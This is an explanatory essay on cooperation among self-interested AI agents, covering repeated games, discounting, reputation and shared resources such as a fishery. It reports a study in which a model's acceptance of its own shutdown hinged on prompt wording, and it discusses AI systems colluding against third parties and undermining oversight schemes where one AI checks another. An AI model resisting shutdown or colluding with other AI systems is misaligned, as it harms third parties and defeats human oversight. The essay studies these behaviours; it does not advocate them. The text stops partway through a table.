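# When AI agents cooperate: repeated interaction, shared resources, environmental uncertainty and long-lived goals

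## The cooperation problem and the four conditions

Economists and biologists have long asked why self-interested individuals help one another when helping means giving something up. The same question now applies to AI agents that buy, sell, write code and use shared services for different owners. Here, a self-interested agent acts to raise its own payoff, whatever that payoff measures, and gives no weight to the payoffs of others. A natural conjecture is that such agents will come to cooperate when four conditions hold together: they interact repeatedly, depend on a shared resource, have long-lived goals and are uncertain about their environment.

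Suppose five agents fish the same lake and each wants the largest catch over the long run. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake is full again next month, so the fishing can go on indefinitely. This scenario comes from *Cooperate or Collapse*, in which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models and found that most could not keep this kind of resource going for a year.

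If one agent takes 11 tons instead of 10, it gains a ton, but the 49 tons left in the water grow to only 98. For the lake to refill, the five must together catch 48 tons the following month, 2 fewer than usual. If they split that shortfall equally, the agent that took more loses only 0.4 of a ton next month in exchange for the ton it gained. An agent with the lake to itself would lose the full 2 tons, so it would take the extra ton only if it valued a ton next month at less than half a ton today. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't empty the lake. But if all five agents share the lake and each takes 11 tons by the same reasoning, each gains 1 ton now and gives up 2 the month after.

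This is a social dilemma: each agent gains by defecting, yet all do worse when all defect. From here on, cooperation means an action that an agent takes at some loss to itself and that leaves the group better off than if everyone withheld it. Defection means taking the individual gain instead. Many interactions are not dilemmas. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that agents may have purely common interests and only need to coordinate, or purely opposed interests and have nothing to cooperate about. Dilemmas occur in the wide range between these extremes, where interests partly agree.

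### The donation game

The simplest dilemma has two players and no fish. In the donation game each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Take b = 3 and c = 1. One player's payoffs are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns 1 more either way, a self-interested player defects in a single round. Two such players earn 0 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

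The donation game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in the field. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the table that *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses to introduce the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the experiments of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), nine language-model agents play the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5.

### Repetition, states and learning

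An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-round donation game.

A repeated game is the same game played over many rounds by players who can react to what happened before. They can use strategies that make no sense in a single round, such as a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until someone defects and then punishing the defection. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that repeated games have a great many equilibria, including both steady cooperation and steady defection. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which one the players end up in.

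The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 2 in every round is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20 in total when δ = 0.9, but only 4 when δ = 0.5. δ can represent patience or the chance that there will be another round. Experimenters who work with people usually use the second meaning, making a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues.

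In the lake, the amount of fish changes between rounds, as do the players' memories. A stochastic game is a repeated game with a state, such as a fish stock, that the players' actions change. Computer scientists often call it a "Markov game". Each round's actions determine the payoffs and the probability of moving to each possible next state. Despite the name "stochastic", the changes need not involve chance. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with one state.

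Many of the artificial agents in this literature acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. In a common form, the program keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random, which researchers call exploration. An independent learner does this using only its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. That environment changes as the other agents learn. A language-model agent, by contrast, is a large language model, trained mainly on text, that acts through tools or game moves over many steps. It starts the game with habits from its training, which may include being nice.

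### The four conditions

Repeated interaction encourages cooperation because people behave better towards those they will meet again. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe this as many game theorists' default explanation for the cooperation we see around us, since we might gain by cheating someone today but are likely to run into that person later. They also note that some games happen only once. Nuclear war is an example, because nobody would get to apply the lessons of the first one to a second.

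A shared resource is a stock, service or infrastructure that several agents use and that each can change for the others. Sharing a resource may promote cooperation, but it is also a source of the cooperation problem. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put learning agents in a video-game orchard where apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. An agent alone learned to harvest sustainably. A group of independent learners became so good at picking apples that they stripped the trees. At the worst point of training, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Each agent kept the gain from the apples it picked, but the loss of regrowth affected the whole group.

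A changing shared resource can be expected to help cooperation because damage to it also harms whoever caused it, even if no other agent notices or retaliates. In a game with both reciprocity and a changing resource, a defector loses goodwill and also has to live off a poorer stock. AI agents already share such resources, or soon will. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention communication networks, web services and roads, and imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Agents that run for a long time also interact through shared files, code, databases and queues. *Artificial Id* (2026) discusses these channels and argues that cooperation lasts if it improves outcomes, and that concealment and deception last under the same condition.

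A long-lived goal is an objective that the agent, or a successor acting for it, will still be pursuing when the consequences of today's action arrive. This condition is about the agent rather than its situation, so repeated interaction doesn't guarantee it. An agent could meet the same partner a hundred times and still have no reason to protect the relationship if its training rewarded each meeting separately. The discount factor, δ, combines the chance of another round with the weight the agent gives to payoffs in that round. If the chance is 0.9 and the agent gives those payoffs 0.8 times the weight of today's, δ is 0.72.

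A person's successor is obviously the same person next week, but an AI agent's successor is much less clear. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) gave the model GPT Sol 5.6 the choice, in a simulated economy, to accept its own shutdown so that another instance could receive 10,000 extra credits. The model usually agreed when the prompt called the other instance its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork", although both prompts described the same duplicate of everything in the model's context. A theory that relies on an agent's concern for its own future has to specify which future that is, and at present the answer can depend on one word in the prompt.

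Researchers usually expect these three conditions to help. They disagree about uncertainty, and its effect depends a good deal on what the agents are uncertain about. An agent that catches less than it expected may not know whether a neighbour cheated or fish were scarce that year, so it may punish a neighbour that did nothing wrong or let a cheat go unpunished. But uncertainty about when the game will end is a standard condition for cooperation, because agents that know a round is the last have no future cooperation to protect.

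Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, compared simulated populations that could see the state of their environment with populations that could not. Seeing the state usually raised cooperation, but in some games it lowered it, which they call a "benefit of ignorance". Changing one rule could reverse the effect. In two of their games, mutual cooperation kept the players in a rich state and any defection moved them to a poor one. If the players then returned to the rich state automatically, they needed to see the state to cooperate much, but if returning required at least one of them to cooperate, they cooperated most without seeing it.

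Randomness in the agents' own choices can also help them cooperate. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a changing environment, a moderate amount of exploration kept sufficiently patient learners from settling into defection. Because this randomness comes from the agents, the result isn't evidence about the effects of environmental uncertainty.

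### What "joint precondition" could mean

Calling the four conditions joint preconditions could mean that each is necessary, so that self-interested agents stop cooperating if any one is removed. This is the boldest claim and the easiest to refute, because one good counterexample is enough. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a strong candidate, in which programs play a single round but can read each other's source code first. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself gives its opponent a reason to be such a copy, and both cooperate even though no further rounds follow. Repetition is therefore necessary at most for agents that lack devices of this kind. A weaker claim of necessity looks safer. In laboratory games with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium,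 it fell to low levels as the players gained experience.

Another possible meaning is that the four conditions are together sufficient for agents to cooperate. Cases where all four hold and cooperation still fails would count against this. There is reason to expect some, because constant defection typically remains an equilibrium of a repeated dilemma however patient the players are. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants and found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating remained attractive despite serious doubt about what the other player would do. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium was not enough to ensure that most people cooperated.

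The weakest reading, and probably the most plausible, is that each condition makes the others more effective. The best evidence for it concerns one pair, repetition and a changing resource. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) simulated a population of players who copied successful strategies in a donation game. Cooperating had a cost of 1 and gave a benefit of 2 after mutual cooperation, but only 1.2 after any defection. The population moved close to full cooperation. Repetition with the benefit fixed at either value produced little cooperation, and a changing resource without repetition produced no more. Because these players evolved by imitation, the results may not apply to learning programs.

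Removing one condition at a time is a good way to test whether each is necessary, but a weaker way to test whether they reinforce each other. If cooperation falls when repeated interaction is removed, repetition may have been adding a fixed amount of cooperation, or it may have been multiplying the effect of the shared resource. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to test both conditions together, each without the other, and neither. Doing this for all four conditions takes sixteen combinations. No published theorem or experiment seems to cover all four at once, so the claim that they are joint preconditions for cooperation is best treated as a conjecture.

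The way an experimenter removes a condition also matters. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared games of random length with games of fixed length, which keep the repetition and remove only the open-ended future. Players were less opportunistic when the length was random. Experience also makes a large difference, so an experimenter who stopped after one game would conclude that repetition hardly matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey gives estimates for a game that, after rescaling, is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Among people playing for the first time, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 raises opening-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent. By the fifteenth game, the same change raises it from 20 to 81 percent.

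AI agents should be easier to study, since, as *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) points out, researchers can generally observe and control their surroundings and even their internal states. But it is hard to establish that the agents are self-interested. Perrault and Wilder distinguish how inclined an agent is to cooperate from whether it has the "preconditions that enable cooperation", and their results show why the distinction is needed. When they told GPT Sol 5.6 that future partners would see its record, it became more generous with credits. Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly every partner generously from the start, and publicity changed little. A model like that will keep cooperating after the experimenter has removed every condition on the list, so its cooperation doesn't refute any claim about self-interested agents. Perrault and Wilder also warn that current models change their behaviour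 dramatically when the framing changes, so results from a single prompt are weak evidence of whether a model is self-interested.

### Cooperation at others' expense

The definition of cooperation given above counts only the benefit to the group that is playing. Suppose the five agents at the lake sell their fish in a nearby town. Taking 10 tons each keeps the lake full, which is good for them and their customers. If they agree to take 5 each, the lake is no fuller next month, since it can't hold more than 100 tons, but fish becomes scarce and the price rises. Each agent is now tempted to sell more than agreed, so the pact is a social dilemma with the same structure as before. Keeping to it is cooperation in the full technical sense, even though it leaves the townspeople with less fish at a higher price.

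Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and note that the classic cases are secretive and harm a third party. Price-fixing is the standard example, and Dafoe and colleagues add bidding rings in auctions and students who share answers in an exam. Secrecy can be hard to identify in software, because simple pricing programs may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages or having anything one could call an intention. Some safety methods also depend on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one system check or argue against another.

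The four conditions don't favour harmless cooperation over harmful cooperation. Sellers who meet every day in the same market and care about next year's profits are well placed to keep prices high, for much the same reasons that fishers are well placed to preserve a fish stock. Judging whether a high rate of cooperation in an experiment is good therefore requires knowing who outside the game it would affect.

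## How repeated play sustains cooperation

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the donation game only if a player's current choice affects how the other player acts later. Whether the effect is large enough depends on how the other player responds to a defection and on the discount factor, δ. For simple strategies, this can be worked out in a few lines of algebra.

### Punishing forever

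Grim trigger is the harshest trigger strategy. A player using it cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If both players use it, each earns b − c in every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects collects b once and at best 0 in every later round, since the other player never cooperates again. Cooperating is therefore better when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b.

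With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must exceed 1/3 to sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. At δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth only about 2.7, while defecting is still worth 3. If δ is the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, as the textbook chapter *Repeated Games* explains. Two self-interested players can therefore sustain cooperation in games that last only slightly more than 1.5 rounds on average.

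The threat also has to be credible, because a player might threaten something it would not want to carry out. Game theorists test for this with subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, including points that are never reached when everyone follows the equilibrium. Grim trigger meets this condition. Once the other player is going to defect forever, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return, so the player loses nothing by carrying out the punishment.

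### Forgiving after one round

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if it earned 2 or 3 and switches if it earned 0 or −1. It therefore cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. If two players use this strategy and one defects, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after.

The defector earns b and then 0, when it could have earned b − c twice. Everything from the third round on is the same either way. So cooperating is better when

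(b − c) + δ(b − c) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/(b − c).

For b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is 1/2. Players need to be more patient under win-stay, lose-shift than under grim trigger because a defection loses them only one later round of cooperation instead of all of them. If b is no more than twice c, win-stay, lose-shift fails at any δ, since the b − c lost in one later round can't outweigh the c gained today. Grim trigger works for any b larger than c, provided δ is high enough. But after a single accidental or misread defection, players using it never cooperate again, which is a good reason to prefer the more forgiving strategy.

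*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two thresholds as conditions for stable cooperation among reinforcement learners. Under grim trigger, however, cooperation can break down when δ is high and exploration is rare.

### Why tit-for-tat can fail

Tit-for-tat is probably the most famous strategy for this kind of game. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. A player with δ above 1/3 does best to keep cooperating against tit-for-tat, so the strategy deters defection as well as grim trigger does.

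After a defection, the wronged player is supposed to retaliate while the other player, copying the last friendly move, goes back to cooperating. They then swap roles every round indefinitely. The wronged player earns 3, then −1, then 3 again, which at δ = 0.9 is worth about 11. If it cooperated instead of retaliating, both would return to earning 2 per round, which is worth 20. Retaliating is better only if δ is below 1/3, and players that impatient would not have cooperated in the first place.

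Tit-for-tat depends on a threat that a self-interested player would rather not carry out. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the strategy as generically not subgame perfect, meaning that it is subgame perfect only at special parameter values. In the donation game, this requires a discount factor δ of exactly 1/3. Geng and colleagues find a related problem in their learning model, where tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium. A patient agent facing it learns to cooperate unconditionally, and the other agent can then defect without being punished.

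### The folk theorems

Grim trigger is an instance of a general method. Players follow a plan that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the one-round game would, and if anyone departs from the plan, everyone plays that equilibrium forever. Friedman showed in 1971 that this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game whenever players are patient enough. *Repeated Games* gives the threshold for patience as (d − v)/(d − u), where v is a player's payoff per round under the plan, d is the most it could earn in one round by departing, and u is its payoff per round in the punishment equilibrium. In the donation game this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3 again.

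*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended this to harsher punishments. It uses the minimax payoff as its benchmark, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as it can. With two players, any feasible pair of average payoffs above both minimax levels is a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome if δ is close enough to 1. If either player departs from the plan, each plays the strategy that minimizes the other's best possible payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the plan. If either stops punishing early, the punishment restarts from its first round.

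Games with three or more players need an extra condition, because the punishers may suffer as much as the player they are punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin require the set of possible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, which roughly means that the group can reward one player without rewarding everyone equally. Punishers then accept a loss now because they are rewarded for it later. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so it is impossible to punish one without punishing all of them. The minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

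In the donation game, the harsher punishments add nothing, because mutual defection already leaves each player with 0, the worst that one player can impose on the other. Both theorems also assume that players see what the others did in earlier rounds.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorems show that repeated play can sustain cooperation, but they apply equally to other outcomes. Constant defection remains an equilibrium at any discount factor δ. Unconditional cooperation is never an equilibrium, because it leaves defection unpunished.

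Many unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other only in every second round, with permanent mutual defection as the penalty for breaking the pattern. The first player averages 0.5 per round and the second 2.5. The first player still does better than the 0 from mutual defection, and the arrangement is an equilibrium once δ is above about 0.77. Together the players earn 3 per round, compared with 4 if both always cooperated. More patient players can sustain more arrangements of this kind, so raising δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it the obvious outcome.

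This could be a practical problem for AI agents built by different developers. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a post based on research at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Polaris Research Institute, describes a hypothetical case in which two teams each train their agents to behave fairly. The two teams' agents may settle on different equilibria. In the donation game, an agent that defects every second round might meet one that plays grim trigger, which stops cooperating permanently after a single defection. Cooperation would then break down, even though each strategy works well among agents from the same team.

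So testing an agent on its own, or against copies of itself, isn't enough to show that it will cooperate with others. The post suggests that developers could agree beforehand on how their agents will behave, or at least on a bargaining procedure for encounters where a failure would do serious harm. That seems sensible, but the four conditions of repetition, shared resources, long-lived goals and uncertainty don't guarantee that anyone will make such an agreement.

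### When everyone knows the last round

So far the game has had no known end. If both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, cooperation breaks down. In round ten, there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded, so both defect. In round nine, they know that both will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating earns no reward and both defect again. The same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning from the end is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for a thousand rounds as for ten.

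The argument depends on the one-round game having a single equilibrium. If it has several, players can reward good behaviour by playing the better one in the last round. *Repeated Games* has a two-round example in which a player gives up a gain of 1 in the first round because taking it would lead the opponent to play a second-round equilibrium where the player gets 1 instead of 5. The threat is credible because carrying it out is not against the opponent's interest. The donation game's only equilibrium is defection, so its players cannot make such a threat.

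The argument also needs the length to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge makes cooperation possible. Two agents who both know that a contract ends after 100 rounds might still be able to cooperate if neither can be sure what the other believes about when it ends.

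### Doubt about the other player

Players can also be unsure about one another. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, analysed a game of known length between two players, Row and Column. Column thinks Row is almost certainly self-interested, but that there is a small chance Row can only play tit-for-tat.

If Row ever defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, it reveals that it is self-interested. Both players then know that they are in the ordinary game, so they stop cooperating and each earns 0 for the remaining rounds. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for the rest of the game. With this strategy, Column loses at most 1 if Row is self-interested and earns 2 in every round if Row is a tit-for-tat player. If enough rounds are left, even a small chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player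 makes cooperating worthwhile for Column. A self-interested Row therefore has good reason to keep imitating tit-for-tat.

Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on how likely Column thinks it is that Row is a tit-for-tat player, not on the length of the game. If b = 3, c = 1 and that chance is 10 percent, their formula implies that Row imitates tit-for-tat with certainty while more than 52 rounds remain. In any equilibrium that the players couldn't both improve on, nobody defects until the last 53 rounds, so a game of 1,000 rounds would have at least 947 rounds of unbroken cooperation. These limits are loose, and in one of their examples defection should appear only in the final round.

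Row will imitate tit-for-tat even if Column knows that Row is self-interested, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row hopes to fool Column, and Column will play along because it benefits from pretending to be fooled.

Whether doubt about an opponent supports cooperation depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who might enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player could be of this type, defection in every round remained the only equilibrium. If both could be, cooperation for most of the game became possible, but only if each expected it of the other. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that almost any folk-theorem outcome can arise in a long finite game, depending on what type of opponent the players think they might be facing. A small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player supports cooperation, but a small chance of facing some other type could support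 an unequal arrangement.

What others believe about how an AI agent was built may therefore matter as much as how it was actually built. An agent with a reputation for reciprocating could get self-interested partners to cooperate even in a contract with a fixed end date.

People seem to behave roughly as the reputation theory predicts. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the theory directly in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. In other experiments on games of known length, which Dal Bó and Fréchette review, cooperation often starts high and collapses close to zero in the last round. Games with a random end show no such collapse. However, one study of contributions to a public good found that people gave no more when the end was random than when it was fixed.

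### New partners every round

Many agents will deal with a stranger only once. If the stranger defects, its victim can't retaliate, so someone else has to. This can work if the defector's next partner learns about its past behaviour.

In the simplest version, called image scoring, a player who cooperates gets a good reputation and a player who defects gets a bad one. Everyone cooperates with partners they believe to be good and defects against those they know to be bad. Suppose a partner sees a player's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Defecting today saves c. In the next round, the new partner discovers the defection with probability q and withholds b, an expected loss of δqb. Cooperation is stable when this loss is larger than the saving, so

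δq > c/b.

If partners always see an agent's reputation, the condition for cooperation is the same as for grim trigger. With b = 3 and c = 1, partners need to see the reputation at least 37 percent of the time when δ = 0.9, and at least two-thirds of the time when δ = 0.5. Better records can thus make up for less patience, but if δ is below 1/3, even perfect records can't sustain cooperation.

Geng and colleagues obtained this condition in a model where agents always defect against partners with a bad reputation and only learn how to treat the good ones. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a bad partner gets a bad reputation itself and loses an expected δqb. Whenever δq is above c/b, it would do better to help the bad partner and keep its good reputation. Tit-for-tat has essentially the same problem, since any agent patient enough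 to cooperate would also do better by not punishing.

The usual remedy is to record why an agent defected. Under eight sets of rules, known as the "leading eight", a good player can defect against a bad one without losing its reputation. Geng and colleagues find that when reputations are almost always visible, all eight can sustain cooperation if δ exceeds c/b. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Of the kinds of record they compare, the best shows only how a player treated partners who cooperated. A rating system for AI agents that only counted refusals would wrongly penalize agents for refusing to cooperate with defectors.

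### When records are missing

In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium even if partners are anonymous and nobody keeps records. Each player cooperates until it meets a defector and then defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads through the group until others defect against the player who started it. The prospect of this contagion can deter the first defection if the group is small enough and its members are patient enough.

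This arrangement is fragile, because one faulty or stubborn player can set off the collapse of cooperation. Heller and Mohlin show that a small fraction of players committed to fixed behaviour is enough to destroy it. They also find that no perfect equilibrium supports full cooperation when the temptation to defect is greater against a cooperator than against a defector, even if players can see several of their partner's past actions. In the donation game the temptation is equal in both cases, because defecting always gains the player c, so this result doesn't settle whether full cooperation is possible there.

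Cooperation is also harder to sustain when players can erase evidence of what they did, as they can in the games examined in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024). If at least one player gives up no more by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector, players never cooperate in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs, even if they are patient and expect to live long. The donation game meets this condition, since cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by c. In games where defecting is more tempting against a cooperator than against a defector, some cooperation can survive if players have lives of intermediate length. An AI agent that can discard its account and open a new one is much like a player that can erase its record, so reputation may need identities that are hard to replace.

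Groups in laboratory experiments have had little success sustaining cooperation without records of past play. Duffy and Ochs, whose experiment Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, matched people randomly and anonymously in groups of 6 and 14, with a 0.9 chance of another round. The threat of defection spreading through the group could have supported cooperation in equilibrium, but cooperation fell to about the level of a one-round game. In fixed pairs with the same payoffs, it rose with experience. Another experiment found substantial cooperation in groups of four, but its payoffs were so favourable that people would have cooperated a good deal even in a single round. About a third of the strategies in that experiment were unconditional cooperation, which does not punish defection.

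### What people do in fixed pairs

The cleanest test of the theory comes from experiments in which people play with a fixed partner and see every move, and the theory predicts their behavior reasonably well. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, 49 percent of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent when it could not. The difference is large, but about half of the participants defected even when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium.

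The main reason appears to be doubt about what the other player will do. The threshold for grim trigger applies only if a player is certain that the other is using it. If the other player instead uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, a player who cooperates first risks losing 1 and getting nothing back. The last column below gives the value of p above which grim trigger beats always defecting when b = 3 and c = 1.

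| δ | Average number of rounds | Can grim trigger be an equilibrium? | Confidence needed in the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | No | No amount is enough |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | Yes | 75% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | Yes | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | Yes | 6% |

At δ = 0.4, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player would attempt it only if fairly confident that its partner will cooperate too. Even a small chance of a cooperative partner is enough when δ = 0.9. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when the required confidence is below 50 percent, which here means that δ is above 1/2.

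Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as much as in one-round games. Where it was risk dominant, 56 percent cooperated in the first round of the seventh game and 63 percent in the first round of the fifteenth. Even risk dominance didn't guarantee that most people would cooperate.

Experience can move a group toward cooperation or away from it. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their partner in the previous game had done so, even though the new partner was usually someone else. They were another 6 points more likely if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds rather than 5. A few early encounters could therefore lead two groups playing under the same rules to form quite different habits, particularly when they start out close to the required level of confidence.

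Most behavior in these games fits one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Win-stay, lose-shift is rare, despite its theoretical advantages. The popularity of tit-for-tat fits poorly with the theory, because the strategy relies on punishments that self-interested players should not want to carry out. People punish defection, but they don't seem to limit themselves to punishments consistent with subgame perfection.

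The theory assumes that players are self-interested, and Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most of the cooperation was strategic. In one experiment, participants could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last, and they defected more if it was. In another, people who gave away more money in a separate task cooperated more when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could be, generosity made no detectable difference, and most participants said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

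## What a shared resource changes

In the donation game, a defection changes what the players remember but not the next round's payoffs. A shared resource can affect cooperation in three further ways. Agents become rivals when one agent's use leaves less for the others. Damage to the resource links their outcomes, because it hurts everyone who depends on it. Agents may also learn what others did from the traces they leave in the resource. Most real resources combine all three, but each affects cooperation differently.

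### Rivalry, shared fate and information

Suppose a company gives a team of agents a shared budget of a million tokens a day, tokens being the units of text that language-model providers charge for. The agents are rivals because any token one of them spends is unavailable to the rest. But if the budget refills at midnight regardless of how much they used, no agent can reduce the next day's supply. The agents then face a social dilemma only if they waste tokens, for example by spending them early on minor tasks before another agent can use them.

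The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used the term common-pool resource for a resource that runs out with use and is hard to keep people away from. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she explains that food also runs out but is easy to withhold from people who haven't paid, while a weather forecast is hard to withhold but doesn't run out. In computing, exclusion is often a design choice. The company could end the rivalry over tokens by giving each agent its own quota, but fish are much harder to divide this way.

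When agents share a server, each agent's use affects the others. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes users who compete for limited graphics-processor memory and impose queuing delays on one another. An agent that crashes the server with too many requests also loses the service, so it has a reason to limit its use.

That reason weakens as the number of users grows. Suppose an action gains an agent g now and does damage D next round, which n agents bear equally. The agent refrains if δD/n is greater than g, but the group is better off without the action whenever δD is greater than g. In the lake from the first section, an agent fishing alone won't take an extra ton if δ is above 1/2. With two agents, each bears only half of the 2-ton loss, so no δ below 1 is high enough to deter them. Shared fate by itself therefore removes the dilemma only if each agent's own share of the damage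 is large enough to deter it.

A shared file store mainly carries information. When there is plenty of disk space, an agent can write a file that the others can read without taking anything away from them. Biologists studying termites called coordination through traces left in a shared environment stigmergy, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists code repositories and task queues among its forms in software. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents coordinated through a common store although nobody had told them it was shared or asked them to collaborate. One model's agents did so in 50 of 50 trials when their instructions included a line about checking the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 without it. All of them looked at the store once at the start, but without that line they didn't look again after their partner had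 written to it.

Even a signal unrelated to the resource may help agents cooperate. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) found this with simulated fishers that could all see the same repeating sequence of numbers.

Traces matter for cooperation because agents using the strategies in the previous section need to know who defected. A file with an author's name on it gives them that information, but the drop in a fish stock shows only the total catch. If two agents share a lake and there is no randomness, each can work out the other's catch by subtracting its own from the drop in the stock. With five agents, each can tell that someone overfished but not who.

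### The great fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), written with international conflicts over fishing rights in mind, models both rivalry and shared fate. Two countries fish the same waters indefinitely. If their catches leave an amount r in the sea, next round's stock is rᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. Stock is scaled so that it settles at 1 when nobody fishes. With a = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows to 0.5, while a remainder of 0.81 grows only to 0.9.

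Each country's payoff in a round is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling a small catch adds as much to the payoff as doubling a large one. Catches don't affect the price of fish, and the countries interact only through the stock.

The first step is to find what a larger stock is worth. Suppose both countries always catch fixed fractions of the stock. If today's stock is 1 percent larger, today's catch is 1 percent larger, next round's is about *a* percent larger, the one after that *a*² percent, and so on. With discounting, these gains add up to A = 1 + *a*δ + (*a*δ)² + … = 1/(1 − *a*δ). A country's total payoff from a stock x is then A log x plus a constant.

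Now suppose the countries manage the fishery jointly, leave a share s of the stock and split the rest. Leaving aside terms that don't depend on s, each country receives log(1 − s) today and aδA log s from the future. The best s makes the two marginal effects equal:

1/(1 − s) = aδA/s, which simplifies to s = aδ.

If the countries act separately, each takes the other's behaviour as given. Say the other country catches a share m. A country that catches a share k leaves s = 1 − m − k, and it chooses k to maximize log k + aδA log(1 − m − k). The best choice satisfies

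1/k = aδA/s, which simplifies to s = aδ(1 − m).

In other words, each country leaves a fraction aδ of what the other hasn't taken. In equilibrium both catch the same share, so m = (1 − s)/2. Substituting this gives

s = aδ/(2 − aδ).

With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, joint managers leave 45 percent of the stock to regrow, while countries acting separately leave about 29 percent. Each country acting separately takes a bigger share of the fish, 35 percent instead of 27.5, but from a smaller stock, so in the long run it catches about 17 percent less per round than under joint management.

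By the same algebra, n users acting separately leave a share aδ/(n − (n − 1)aδ) to regrow. The table shows this share for a = 0.5.

| δ | Joint management | Two separate users | Five separate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% | 6% |
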